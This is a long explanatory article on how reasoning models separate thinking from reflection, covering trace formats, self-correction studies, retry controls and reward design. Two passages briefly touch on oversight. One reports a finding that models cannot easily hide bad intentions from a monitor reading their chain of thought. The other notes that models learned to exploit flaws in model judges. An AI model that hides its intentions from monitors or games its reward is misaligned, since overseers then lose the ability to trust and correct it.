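# Thinking and Reflection Phases in Reasoning Models

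## What thinking and reflection phases are

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning, called the thinking trace, before it gives a final answer. Such a model often also writes reflection, which is text that evaluates, checks or revises something the model has already written. Reflection can appear within the trace, in a separate labelled block, or in a second run of the model that starts without the first run's reasoning. These forms differ in what information the model can use when checking and in what a developer can measure or reward, though people tend to describe all of them as a model "checking its work".

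### From next-token prediction to reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *What exactly are "reasoning" and "thinking" models?*, a plain-language explainer, equates 16,000 tokens with about 12,000 English words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, then the software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. Each token the model writes becomes part of its own input, which is why it helps to have the model write out its steps. Once it has written "17 × 12 = 204", it can use the 204 in the next line. These steps are called a chain of thought, and users first obtained them by prompting, for example by ending a question with "think step by step".

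Developers later trained this habit into models by two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make example outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer. A program or model that scores an answer's correctness is called a verifier. For a mathematics problem, the verifier compares the result with the known one, and for a coding problem, it runs the code against tests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, made this method famous.

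The reward usually has a second part, given for following the output format, such as putting the trace between the proper tags (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026, *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*). Neither part scores what the trace contains, so a careless check earns as much as a careful one if the final answer is right.

*ThinkRetrieve* (2026) writes the process as x → z → y. The model samples a trace z from the prompt x with probability π(z | x), then samples the answer y from both with probability π(y | x, z). A longer z uses more test-time compute, which is computation done while answering a question rather than during training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) notes that the caller can cap the length of the thinking phase, though less directly than the controls suggest. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical survey, points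 out that whether the extra tokens are worth the delay and the money depends on the task.

On hard questions, reasoning traces often improve accuracy. Ballon and colleagues cut traces off at every tenth of their length, fed the partial traces back to the model and forced an immediate answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, five open models scored between 30.8% and 42.3% with no trace and between 49.0% and 73.1% with the full one. Random tokens of the same length left accuracy close to the no-trace level, so most of the improvement came from the content of the trace. The experiment does not separate the effect of checking from that of exploring.

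### How a model marks off its trace

The mechanics are easiest to see in an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download. DeepSeek's encoding guide for its V4 models gives an example in which the user asks what 2+2 is. The software wraps the question in a prompt that ends with a tag opening a thinking block. The model continues from there, writing "Simple arithmetic.", a closing tag, and then "2 + 2 = 4." A parser splits the text at the closing tag and returns the reasoning and the answer as separate fields. To switch thinking off, the software puts the closing tag in the prompt, so the block is already closed before the model writes anything.

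According to the guide, the software deletes the traces of earlier turns by default in a conversation without tools. If a user then asks "are you sure?", the model has to reflect on its earlier answer without the trace that preceded it.

The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, keeps the tags and adds a setting for reasoning effort. The user can set it to any whole number from 1 to 100, according to AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a repost of DeepSeek's own description. The number is placed in a line of text at the start of the prompt, and *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces that line. The trace and the answer share one token limit. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, warns that if the limit is small, the trace can use all of it and leave the answer empty.

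Other developers also separate reasoning from the answer, but in different formats. OpenAI's gpt-oss models write to an "analysis" channel and then a "final" channel, according to LightLLM's documentation. Kimi's K3 model returns its reasoning and answer in separate fields and offers no way to turn thinking off.

All of these formats separate thinking from the answer. DeepSeek's list of special tokens has a pair for the reasoning block but none for reflection, so exploring and checking share the same block. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes an instruction, used at V4's highest effort setting, for the model to stress-test its logic and write down the hypotheses it rejects, which calls for more reflection but doesn't separate it from the rest of the reasoning.

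### Three arrangements, one wrong product

Suppose a model has to work out how many pens a school has left after buying 17 boxes of 12 pens and handing out 38. The right answer is 204 − 38 = 166, but on its first attempt the model miscalculates 17 × 12 as 194 and arrives at 156.

Mixed reflection can occur anywhere in the thinking trace, without a marked boundary. For example, a trace might read: "17 × 12 = 194. 194 − 38 = 156. Wait, let me check the product. 17 × 10 = 170 and 17 × 2 = 34, which makes 204. So 204 − 38 = 166." The model then ends the trace and answers 166, without mentioning the earlier result of 156.

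With marked reflection, the model completes its first attempt without interruption and gets 156. It then writes a labelled block in the same output: "Reflection: the product is wrong. 17 × 12 is 204, so the answer should be 166." Because the block is labelled, a program can find the evaluation, count its tokens and check whether its verdict is correct.

Separate-context review uses a new model call that receives the problem and the proposed answer, 156, but not the reasoning behind it. The reviewer calculates 166 and so reports that 156 is wrong. If the reviewer only gives a verdict, another step has to replace the answer.

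In the notation of *ThinkRetrieve*, y₀ is the first answer, z is the reasoning behind it and r is the reflection. In both the mixed and the marked arrangement, the model samples r from π(r | x, z, y₀). In separate-context review, it samples r from π(r | x, y₀). Labeling the reflection changes what developers can do with it, but only the new call in separate-context review removes the faulty line "17 × 12 = 194" from the model's input.

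Reviews in a "separate context" can also differ in how much the reviewer sees. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared reviews of finished work under four conditions: with the full session history, with that history plus a first review, with the original request and the work, and with the work alone. Reviewing the work alone makes sense for a document or a program, but it would be useless for the pens example, since nobody can check "156" without the question.

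The numbers 156 and 166 are both candidate answers, meaning complete answers that appear before the model commits to a final one. First-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the first candidate is correct. Self-verification is a model's judgement of whether its own answer or proof is correct. Reflection is corrective when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, as here, and confirmatory when it leaves the answer unchanged. The terms come from *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Confirmatory reflection can leave a wrong answer in place, as when a model rechecks its product, gets 194 again and stays with 156.

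Researchers do not agree on where a reflection begins and ends. Kang and colleagues count everything between one candidate answer and the next, so in the mixed trace everything from "Wait" to 166 is one reflection. *FoE* (2026) counts unbroken spans of explicit self-verification or self-doubt, wherever they occur. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is stricter and excludes any step that mainly calculates, which would keep "Wait, let me check the product" but drop the arithmetic used to check it. A check that comes before any candidate answer counts as reflection in *FoE* and *Self-Verification Dilemma* but not under Kang and colleagues' definition. Figures for how much models reflect are therefore hard to compare across papers.

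### What separation is meant to achieve

Developers and researchers hope to achieve four things by separating evaluation from exploration. Whether any arrangement achieves them is a different question.

The most intuitive reason to review an answer in a fresh context is to find errors without being committed to the reasoning that produced them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives this some support. It reports that models whose training data held few examples of error correction rarely flag their own mistakes, though they do flag mistakes in text that comes from elsewhere. A fresh context presents the model's own answer as text from elsewhere. *Cross-Context Review* credited its better results to this effect, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-examined those reviews and found no significant difference. *Self-Correction Bench* also found that appending the word "Wait" after an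 error was enough to prompt corrections the models otherwise failed to make, so a fresh context is not the only possible remedy.

A second aim is to let training reward evaluation directly. If training rewards only the final answer, the model gets no reward for correctly stating that "the product is wrong." Once the verdict has a known location, a developer can score it. *DeepSeek-V4* does something similar. For tasks with no automatic check, the same network that produces answers also grades them, and the developers apply reinforcement learning to the grading as well. However, the network grades in a separate role that supplies rewards during training, rather than writing a reflection block under its own answers.

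Separating thinking from reflection might also help decide when to stop. A model that has reached 166 can stop, recheck or start over, and in a mixed trace only the flow of the text determines which it does. An explicit verdict is something the surrounding software can act on. *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (2026) defines self-reflection as the system monitoring its own draft and then taking a control action, such as retrieving more evidence, revising or abstaining. The paper claims only a mechanism of the system, not an inner faculty of the model, which is a sensible way to read the word "reflection" generally.

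The fourth aim is to abstain, or admit failure. A reviewer that can tell 156 is wrong but cannot find the right number could still say so, and many users would find that more useful than being given 156 with confidence.

The arrangements do not serve these aims equally well. Removing the old reasoning requires a new context. To score a verdict or act on it, a program must be able to find it, which either a marked block or a separate call makes possible. A mixed trace is enough for the model to admit failure.

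### The accuracy balance

Whatever the arrangement, reflection that can change an answer can change it in either direction. Let a be the first-answer accuracy. Let c be the chance that reflection turns a wrong answer right, and d the chance that it turns a right answer wrong. After reflection, the correct answers are the ones that were right and survived, a(1 − d), together with the ones that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − a)c. Subtracting the starting accuracy a leaves

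change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ad.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) split self-correction into the ability to keep right answers and the ability to fix wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that the formula is an accounting identity rather than a model, because it always holds on a fixed set of problems when correctness is tested the same way before and after self-correction.

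Take c = 0.10 and d = 0.02, so that reflection fixes one wrong answer in ten and spoils one right answer in fifty. On 1,000 problems:

| First-answer accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 12 | +2.8 points |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | +0.4 points |
| 90% | 10 | 18 | −0.8 points |
| 95% | 5 | 19 | −1.4 points |

Reflection corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones at the same rates in every row, but a stronger model leaves fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. For reflection to raise accuracy, c must exceed d multiplied by a/(1 − a). Reitich points out that this multiplier grows quickly, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, if reflection spoils more than one right answer in nineteen, no rate of correction can make up for it. Zhang (2026) derives the same relation in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own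 Revisions?* and considers it especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

The same balance limits repeated self-correction. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends it to many rounds by treating the two rates as constant. Accuracy then approaches c/(c + d), which is 83.3% with the numbers above, so a model that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 90% gets worse. Constant rates are a strong assumption, since the errors that survive the first round are presumably harder to correct.

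There are also two reasons to expect c itself to fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. In its sample, calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of those of a stronger DeepSeek model. Rechecking can catch a slip like 17 × 12 = 194 but tends to miss a misreading of the problem. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the paper tested models well behind current ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found smaller gains for its stronger model and suggests that when a model already corrects itself while reasoning, a later revision step has less to fix.

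That second reason also makes the letter a easy to misread. For mixed reflection, a refers to the first candidate answer inside the trace, 156 in the example. For a separate-context review of the same model, a refers to the answer at the end of the trace, 166, after mixed reflection has taken place. The review therefore starts from a different and probably higher baseline. The rates c and d also change with the instruction, the task and the material the reviewer receives, so Reitich treats them as measurements of one specified operation, not as traits of a model.

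Reflection can still help strong models, because d can fall too. If reflection never spoiled a right answer, the balance would reduce to (1 − a)c, which is small for a strong model but never negative, and the only drawback would be the extra tokens. The balance also doesn't measure the fourth aim. It scores an honest "I could not solve this" the same as a wrong answer, so a system that learned to abstain instead of guessing wrongly would show no gain in accuracy.

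## Prompting a model to reflect on its answer

The simplest way to make a model reflect is to ask it to. A user or program sends the model a question, returns the answer with a request for criticism, and then asks for a revised version. This needs no training, and much of the early research on reflection used it. The method falls between marked reflection and separate-context review. A program can find the critique because a separate prompt requested it, but the model's context usually still includes its answer and written working. With a reasoning model, however, the software may remove the thinking trace before the second request.

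The experiments of 2023 and 2024 used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which wrote no separate thinking trace and were far weaker than current models. The experiments are still worth knowing about because they exposed mistakes in measuring reflection that are just as easy to make in newer tests.

### Generate, critique, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the procedure its best-known form. One model M does all the work under three prompts. The first prompt asks for an answer to the question x, the second asks for feedback on that answer, and the third asks for a revision in the light of everything written so far:

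y₀ = M(p_gen, x)

fbₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

In the pens example, y₀ would be 156 with its working, fb₀ might be "the product is wrong", and y₁ would be 166. The second and third steps repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal, for at most four rounds. The prompts include worked examples of feedback that names a specific fault and remedy. In one, a program sums the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula n(n+1)/2 should replace it, and the revised program uses the formula. Apart from such examples, M receives no outside help, so the only feedback it gets is its own.

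The gains were very large on some of the seven tasks. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and its score for writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%. Scores in mathematics barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics rose above five points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, which suggests that the model could fix some errors it could not find itself.

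Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a similar loop for agents, models that act in an environment over many steps. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model call turns the score and the record of the attempt into a written lesson. The actor then restarts the task with the most recent lessons, usually one to three, in its prompt. With this method, agents completed 130 of 134 household tasks in the text game AlfWorld and scored 91% on the coding test HumanEval, where GPT-4 alone scored 80%.

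The evaluator used different information for each task. For programming, the model wrote its own tests. In AlfWorld, a simple rule could flag an attempt that exceeded 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the reference answer, so the answer key determined whether the agent needed to try again.

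### The answer key in the loop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) centred their objection on this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Several published methods used the correct answers to end the loop as soon as the model got a question right, so reflection could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the accuracy balance, this sets d to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. The model also finds out when its answer is wrong, which rules out one of the options on a multiple-choice question.

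Huang and colleagues ran the procedure first with the answer key and then without it, when the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on grade-school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice common sense (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA.

| Model and test | First answer | Reflection with the answer key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
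| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Without the answer key, every gain disappeared. The sharpest drop in accuracy was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues attributed it to wrong options that sound relevant, which a model readily picks when pressed to reconsider. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The researchers concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

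Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make reflection seem more effective than it is. In the sentence-writing task from *Self-Refine*, the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the initial prompt had. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, well above any score reflection had reached. Reflecting on those answers lowered the score to 75.1.

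Even without the answer key, asking a model to "find the problems with your answer" suggests that there are some. The wording of the instruction mattered a good deal for Llama 2. After one round, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 43.5% under one instruction and only to 58% under another.

### The three-stage test of 2024

Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, designed a test that doesn't use the answer key and mostly avoids hinting that the model's answer is wrong. In the exploration stage, the model answers the question four times, each time without seeing its other answers. In the reflection stage, it critiques each answer separately. In the revision stage, it receives all four answers with their critiques and writes a final one. There is only one round, so the model never gets a second request that might imply its last revision had failed. A control condition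 keeps the four answers but leaves out the critiques, which separates the effect of the critiques from the effect of seeing several answers.

The main experiments used a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023. Critiques improved results on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. On TruthfulQA, an automatic score of closeness to the reference answers was 66.8 with ordinary prompting, 60.7 with the four answers alone and 72.8 with critiques. On HotpotQA, where people checked the answers to 1,000 questions by hand, accuracy was 80.3% with ordinary prompting, 80.8% with the four answers alone and 76.2% with critiques. Since the four answers alone did not lower accuracy, the loss of about four points came from the critiques.

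To find out why, Li and colleagues grouped the HotpotQA questions by human ratings of difficulty and by the share of first attempts that were correct. They then repeated the analysis with ten attempts per question, adding artificial wrong answers so that each difficulty level covered the full range of accuracy. Reflection helped when the share of correct attempts was below about 20% for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones, and it hurt above those levels.

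Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since a revision can only lower accuracy when all ten attempts are right and can only raise it when all are wrong. That does not explain why the turning point moves with difficulty, or why it comes so early for easy questions. How the model revises offers part of an explanation. It mostly went with the majority when it saw only the attempts, but did so much less when it also saw critiques, and departing from the majority is a poor policy when the majority is right.

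Li and colleagues recommend reflection for hard questions where first attempts are unreliable. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because users seldom know what share of the attempts is right. The researchers tried having GPT-4 estimate that share, but the results were unsatisfactory. They suggest using disagreement among the attempts instead.

### Reflection or just a second attempt

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used an open-ended task instead of questions with one right answer. It asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model, to supply items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In the classic item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new item must have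 a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, be clear and not too mathematical, and not copy a published item. The models had to invent four items in half of the 64 sessions and find existing trick questions from outside the test in the other half.

Three other model calls graded each item, and an item failed if any of them rejected it. In three conditions, the model then had to explain each failure and write advice for itself before trying again. The advice was an explanation, keywords or step-by-step instructions, depending on the condition. In a fourth condition, called "retry", the model had to replace the failed items without writing an explanation or advice.

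The average share of valid items rose from 0.230 to 0.441 after reflection, but the score could not have fallen, because the procedure told the models which items had failed and kept the ones that had passed. Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.36% repeated the original category of error. Some repetition would happen by chance, since a few categories accounted for most failures. Weatherhead and colleagues put the chance level at 74.69%, about eleven points lower than the observed rate. In one session, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoned that it was not part of the test, and proposed it again after reflecting.

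Reasoning models had no advantage over the others. The paper's text reports a mean gain of 0.036 for reasoning models and 0.111 for the others, but the results in its table average about 0.22 for both groups. Neither set of numbers favors reasoning models. With eight sessions per model and only moderate agreement between the graders and human judges, the study could not have detected a small difference.

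The retry condition is the most useful part of the design. A model's output varies between attempts, so a model that retries after a failure will sometimes succeed by luck. Suppose that a second attempt at a failed item succeeds 23% of the time, as the first does. The share of valid items then rises from 0.230 to 0.230 + 0.770 × 0.230 = 0.407 without any reflection, which is most of the increase to 0.441. The calculation is rough because some sessions are harder than others, but it shows how little of the gain one can credit to reflection without a control.

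More generally, where a grader catches the failures, reflection adds (1 − a)c to a first-answer accuracy of a. If a plain retry fixes a wrong answer with probability q, the part of the gain that is due to reflection is only

(1 − a)(c − q).

Measuring q requires a retry condition. In the test-item study, the results of retrying did not differ significantly from those of writing keywords or instructions. Writing an explanation did better by roughly one item per session, though the difference was not significant within six of the eight models.

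A fair control also has to match the number of attempts. Where no grader exists, the natural comparison is a vote, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a method in which copies of a model debate one another. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%.

Shinn and colleagues tested plain retries in 2023 and reported that they solved none of the HotpotQA questions the agent had failed at first. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *VRL-Bench* when they reran the experiment with GPT-4o-mini on 100 HotpotQA questions and five attempts. Retries without any memory raised accuracy from 36% to 50%, and retries with written reflections raised it to 49%. On AlfWorld, the agent scored 76.1% when it was always shown its reflections, 74.6% when it was never shown them, and 81.3% when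 they were withheld a quarter of the time. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reflection commits the next attempt to one account of what went wrong, and that if this account is incomplete, a fresh start is more likely to find another approach.

### Retry controls on newer models

The same study compared Reflexion with plain retries on two sets of web tasks, using lightweight models from 2026 and six attempts per task. Reflexion did better in four of six settings, helping some models but not others on the same tasks. Its best result was on WebShop, a simulated shop, where GPT-5.4 nano solved 55% of the tasks with reflections and 39% without. GLM-4.7-FlashX did worse with Reflexion on both sets, by four points on WebShop, though that comparison used only 100 tasks.

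The evidence from software repair is less clear. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent retried 181 failed attempts to fix real Python bugs. A plain retry succeeded in 29.8% of cases. In other conditions, the agent also received a written lesson from its failure, the record of the failed attempt, or both. None of the differences between conditions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lesson added about $0.009 to the $0.021 cost of a retry.

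*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of reflection and also tested the most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents had to write programs that solve large optimisation problems by a prescribed method, which splits each problem into a master problem and smaller subproblems. After a failure, an agent either started afresh or first diagnosed the failed program in a separate model call. Retries with a diagnosis succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for fresh starts.

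However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking, because the attempts that followed a diagnosis also had information that a fresh start lacked. The diagnosing model saw the failed code, its output and a written verdict from a judge that had read the code, and the next attempt received both the old code and the advice. The benefit also depended heavily on the feedback. When the judge had rejected a program for not following the method, the feedback identified the defect, and the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the only problem was that the program's solution wasn't good enough, the diagnosing model learned only that the solution had to improve, and most of the remaining failures were of this kind.

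Reflection also had little room to improve the results. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 81 problems on the first attempt. Within ten attempts, nine of the twelve models solved every problem by starting afresh each time, and ten did so with reflection. Cheng and colleagues pool their success rates over all retries, so an agent that keeps failing the same problem strongly affects the 39% figure. After one retry, the two policies were within about four points of each other for GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and neither was consistently ahead.

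### When the model gets no outside feedback

In all of these agent experiments, the model is told at least that it has failed. Tests without that information are closer to a user typing "check your answer", and their results are weaker.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, from law essays to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. An answer passed only if it met all of them. Over five turns of unguided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose 1.8 points to 31.3%, GPT-5's rose 1.7 points, and DeepSeek-R1's fell 0.1 points. When the models were told which requirements they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

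That second result is less impressive than it sounds, since a list of missing points gives away much of the answer. In a more informative condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist and had to work out for itself what to revise, and its score still rose from 29.5% to 75.8%. So it could evaluate its work against stated criteria but could not supply the criteria itself. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also shrank by 69.7% after the first turn, and the model shifted from searching for errors to confirming that its answer looked fine.

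Whether a model can check an answer against explicit conditions also explains much of the variation in results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, the 2026 study that found smaller gains for stronger models. The clearest gains came on SAT problems, which ask for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. These problems are hard to solve but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7%, and across all five models, revision made right answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems. Every model gained fewer points on expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam than on SAT. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about one point, because it corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions and made a right answer wrong on 9.3%. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and did worse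 as a result.

The study does not compare revision with voting over several independent answers, so it cannot show that revision is the better use of the same computation. Simply asking again is a weak alternative, at least for small models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) told small models only that their previous answer was incorrect and asked again. It found small, inconsistent gains, even though this feedback nearly gives away the answer to a yes-or-no question.

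Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K but still changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Zhang also held the first answers fixed and varied the instruction, using 11 models and five wordings on BoolQ. All five wordings lowered accuracy on average, and a neutral request lowered it the least. Pushing the model harder to change its answer turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

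Huang and colleagues' title is therefore too strong for newer models, which sometimes correct themselves without help. But the paper's diagnosis has held up fairly well, since the gains are largest where checking is easy. The models in these three studies are already at least a generation behind those that Cheng and colleagues tested. A comparable test of the strongest models, with no outside feedback and a proper control, would be more useful than another test on GSM8K.

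### Dictating phases inside the thinking trace

All the procedures so far use a separate model call for the critique. Models are bad at following instructions about their own thinking traces, so prompting a reasoning model to separate the phases within its trace is not a reliable substitute. Such a prompt would tell the model to explore first, then stop, then check the result under a separate heading. If the model followed it, the prompt would turn mixed reflection into marked reflection without the extra calls.

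In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a test of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The frontier models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. The failures usually did not come from misunderstanding the instruction. The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking it, then continued to do so. *ReasonIF* (2025) had already found that many models followed instructions in their answers but not in their reasoning.

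Larger models complied somewhat more often. Compliance fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning, which cut one open model's score by more than a factor of ten over the course of training. OpenAI welcomes the result because a model that cannot control its trace will have difficulty hiding bad intentions from a monitor that reads it. Low compliance also makes it harder to impose a structure on the trace.

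None of OpenAI's instructions concerned phases, so how well models would follow such instructions can only be inferred. A request to explore and then check may well be easier to follow than a ban on capital letters, because reasoning models already do both. A request to keep all checking out of the first phase and all new exploration out of the second is different, because the model would have to suppress a habit for thousands of tokens.

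Anyone who relies on such a prompt should check the traces for the phases, which is impossible when the provider hides them. Asking for the critique in the visible answer or in a separate call is safer. A model probably has to be trained to keep the phases reliably separate within the trace.

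## How reflection arises from training on examples and final answers

Developers have trained models to reflect without rewarding the quality of the reflection. One way is to fine-tune a model on example texts in which the writer makes a mistake and corrects it. The best-known attempt at marked reflection used this method. Another way is to reward correct final answers, in which case reflection may become more common if it helps the model reach them. This method produced the mixed reflection found in DeepSeek-R1 and its successors.

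### Fine-tuning on marked examples

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and called it "the world's top open-source model". According to the model card, Hugging Face's *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B*, the model reasons between thinking tags and gives its final answer between output tags. When it detects an error in its reasoning, it corrects it between reflection tags inside the thinking section. In a demonstration reproduced by the news site The Decoder, the model first answers Venus when asked which planet is closest to the sun, then reflects and changes its answer to Mercury.

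This is marked reflection, although the block sits inside the thinking trace instead of after it. The tags signal that the model has found a mistake, so a check that finds nothing wrong is left untagged. Counting the blocks therefore shows how often the model flagged an error, but not how often it checked for one.

The startup Glaive generated the training examples with other software. Fine-tuning on a text y₁, …, y_T that follows a prompt x minimises

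loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which makes each token of the example more probable. Nothing in this sum depends on whether the correction was needed. The sum also covers the mistake, unless the developer leaves those tokens out, so a model that trains on "Venus, no, Mercury" may learn to write Venus first.

Outside evaluators soon struggled to reproduce the announced scores, and some accused Shumer of fraud. Within a week Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, also conceded that the scores could not be reproduced, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (2024). In a post-mortem published about a month after the launch, Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code that mishandled responses from an external service and inflated some results, as VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024)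 recounts. The table gives both sets of scores in per cent.

| Test | Announced | Post-mortem |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 90.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91 | 89.02 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 99.2 | 95.22 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13 | 87.63 |

The post-mortem didn't settle whether the hosted version had been passing users' questions to Anthropic's Claude. Users suspected this because some outputs referred to Claude. Chaudhary reproduced some of this behaviour but denied that Claude was involved, and released the weights, training data and code. One critic replied that a month was long enough to train a new model that behaved the same way.

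The episode shows that the announced scores were wrong and that the launch was careless. It provides very little evidence for or against the method, because the scores combine the effects of a strong base model, the synthetic data, step-by-step reasoning and reflection. A fair test would fine-tune the same Llama model on the same questions with and without the reflection blocks, then count how often a block replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Kang and colleagues have since compared training traces with different amounts of reflection.

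### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its two rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented two models that reflect without special tags for reflection. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained the first, R1-Zero, without worked examples. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning it had only learned to predict text. Their template describes an assistant that first thinks through the problem and then answers, with a pair of tags for each part, but it doesn't mention checking. They kept the template simple to observe what the training itself produced.

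For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. A program gave each output an accuracy reward of 1 or 0 and a format reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, and the two rewards had equal weight. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each output's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

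Training makes an output more probable if its advantage, Aᵢ, is positive and less probable if Aᵢ is negative. Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format and four have the right answer. Each output with the right answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others has −0.58.

Every token in an output shares the same Aᵢ. In the pens example, an output gets +1.73 whether it goes straight to 166, corrects 156 to 166, or reaches 166 and adds an unnecessary recheck. Reflection lowers Aᵢ only when it replaces 166 with a wrong answer. The format reward depends only on the tags, so nonsense inside the right tags can earn it. Guo and colleagues chose not to have another model judge the reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit the flaws of such judges.

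Reflection can still spread under these rewards. Take a simplified case in which the model reaches a point where it either rechecks its work, with probability ρ, or doesn't. Let p_R be the chance of a right final answer if it rechecks and p_N the chance if it does not. The average push that training gives to the log-odds of rechecking is then proportional to

ρ(1 − ρ)(p_R − p_N).

Training makes rechecking more common where it raises accuracy and less common where it lowers accuracy, even though no one scores the recheck itself. But if the model never rechecks, ρ is zero and training has nothing to reinforce, so much depends on whether the base model already rechecks its work.

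### The "aha moment"

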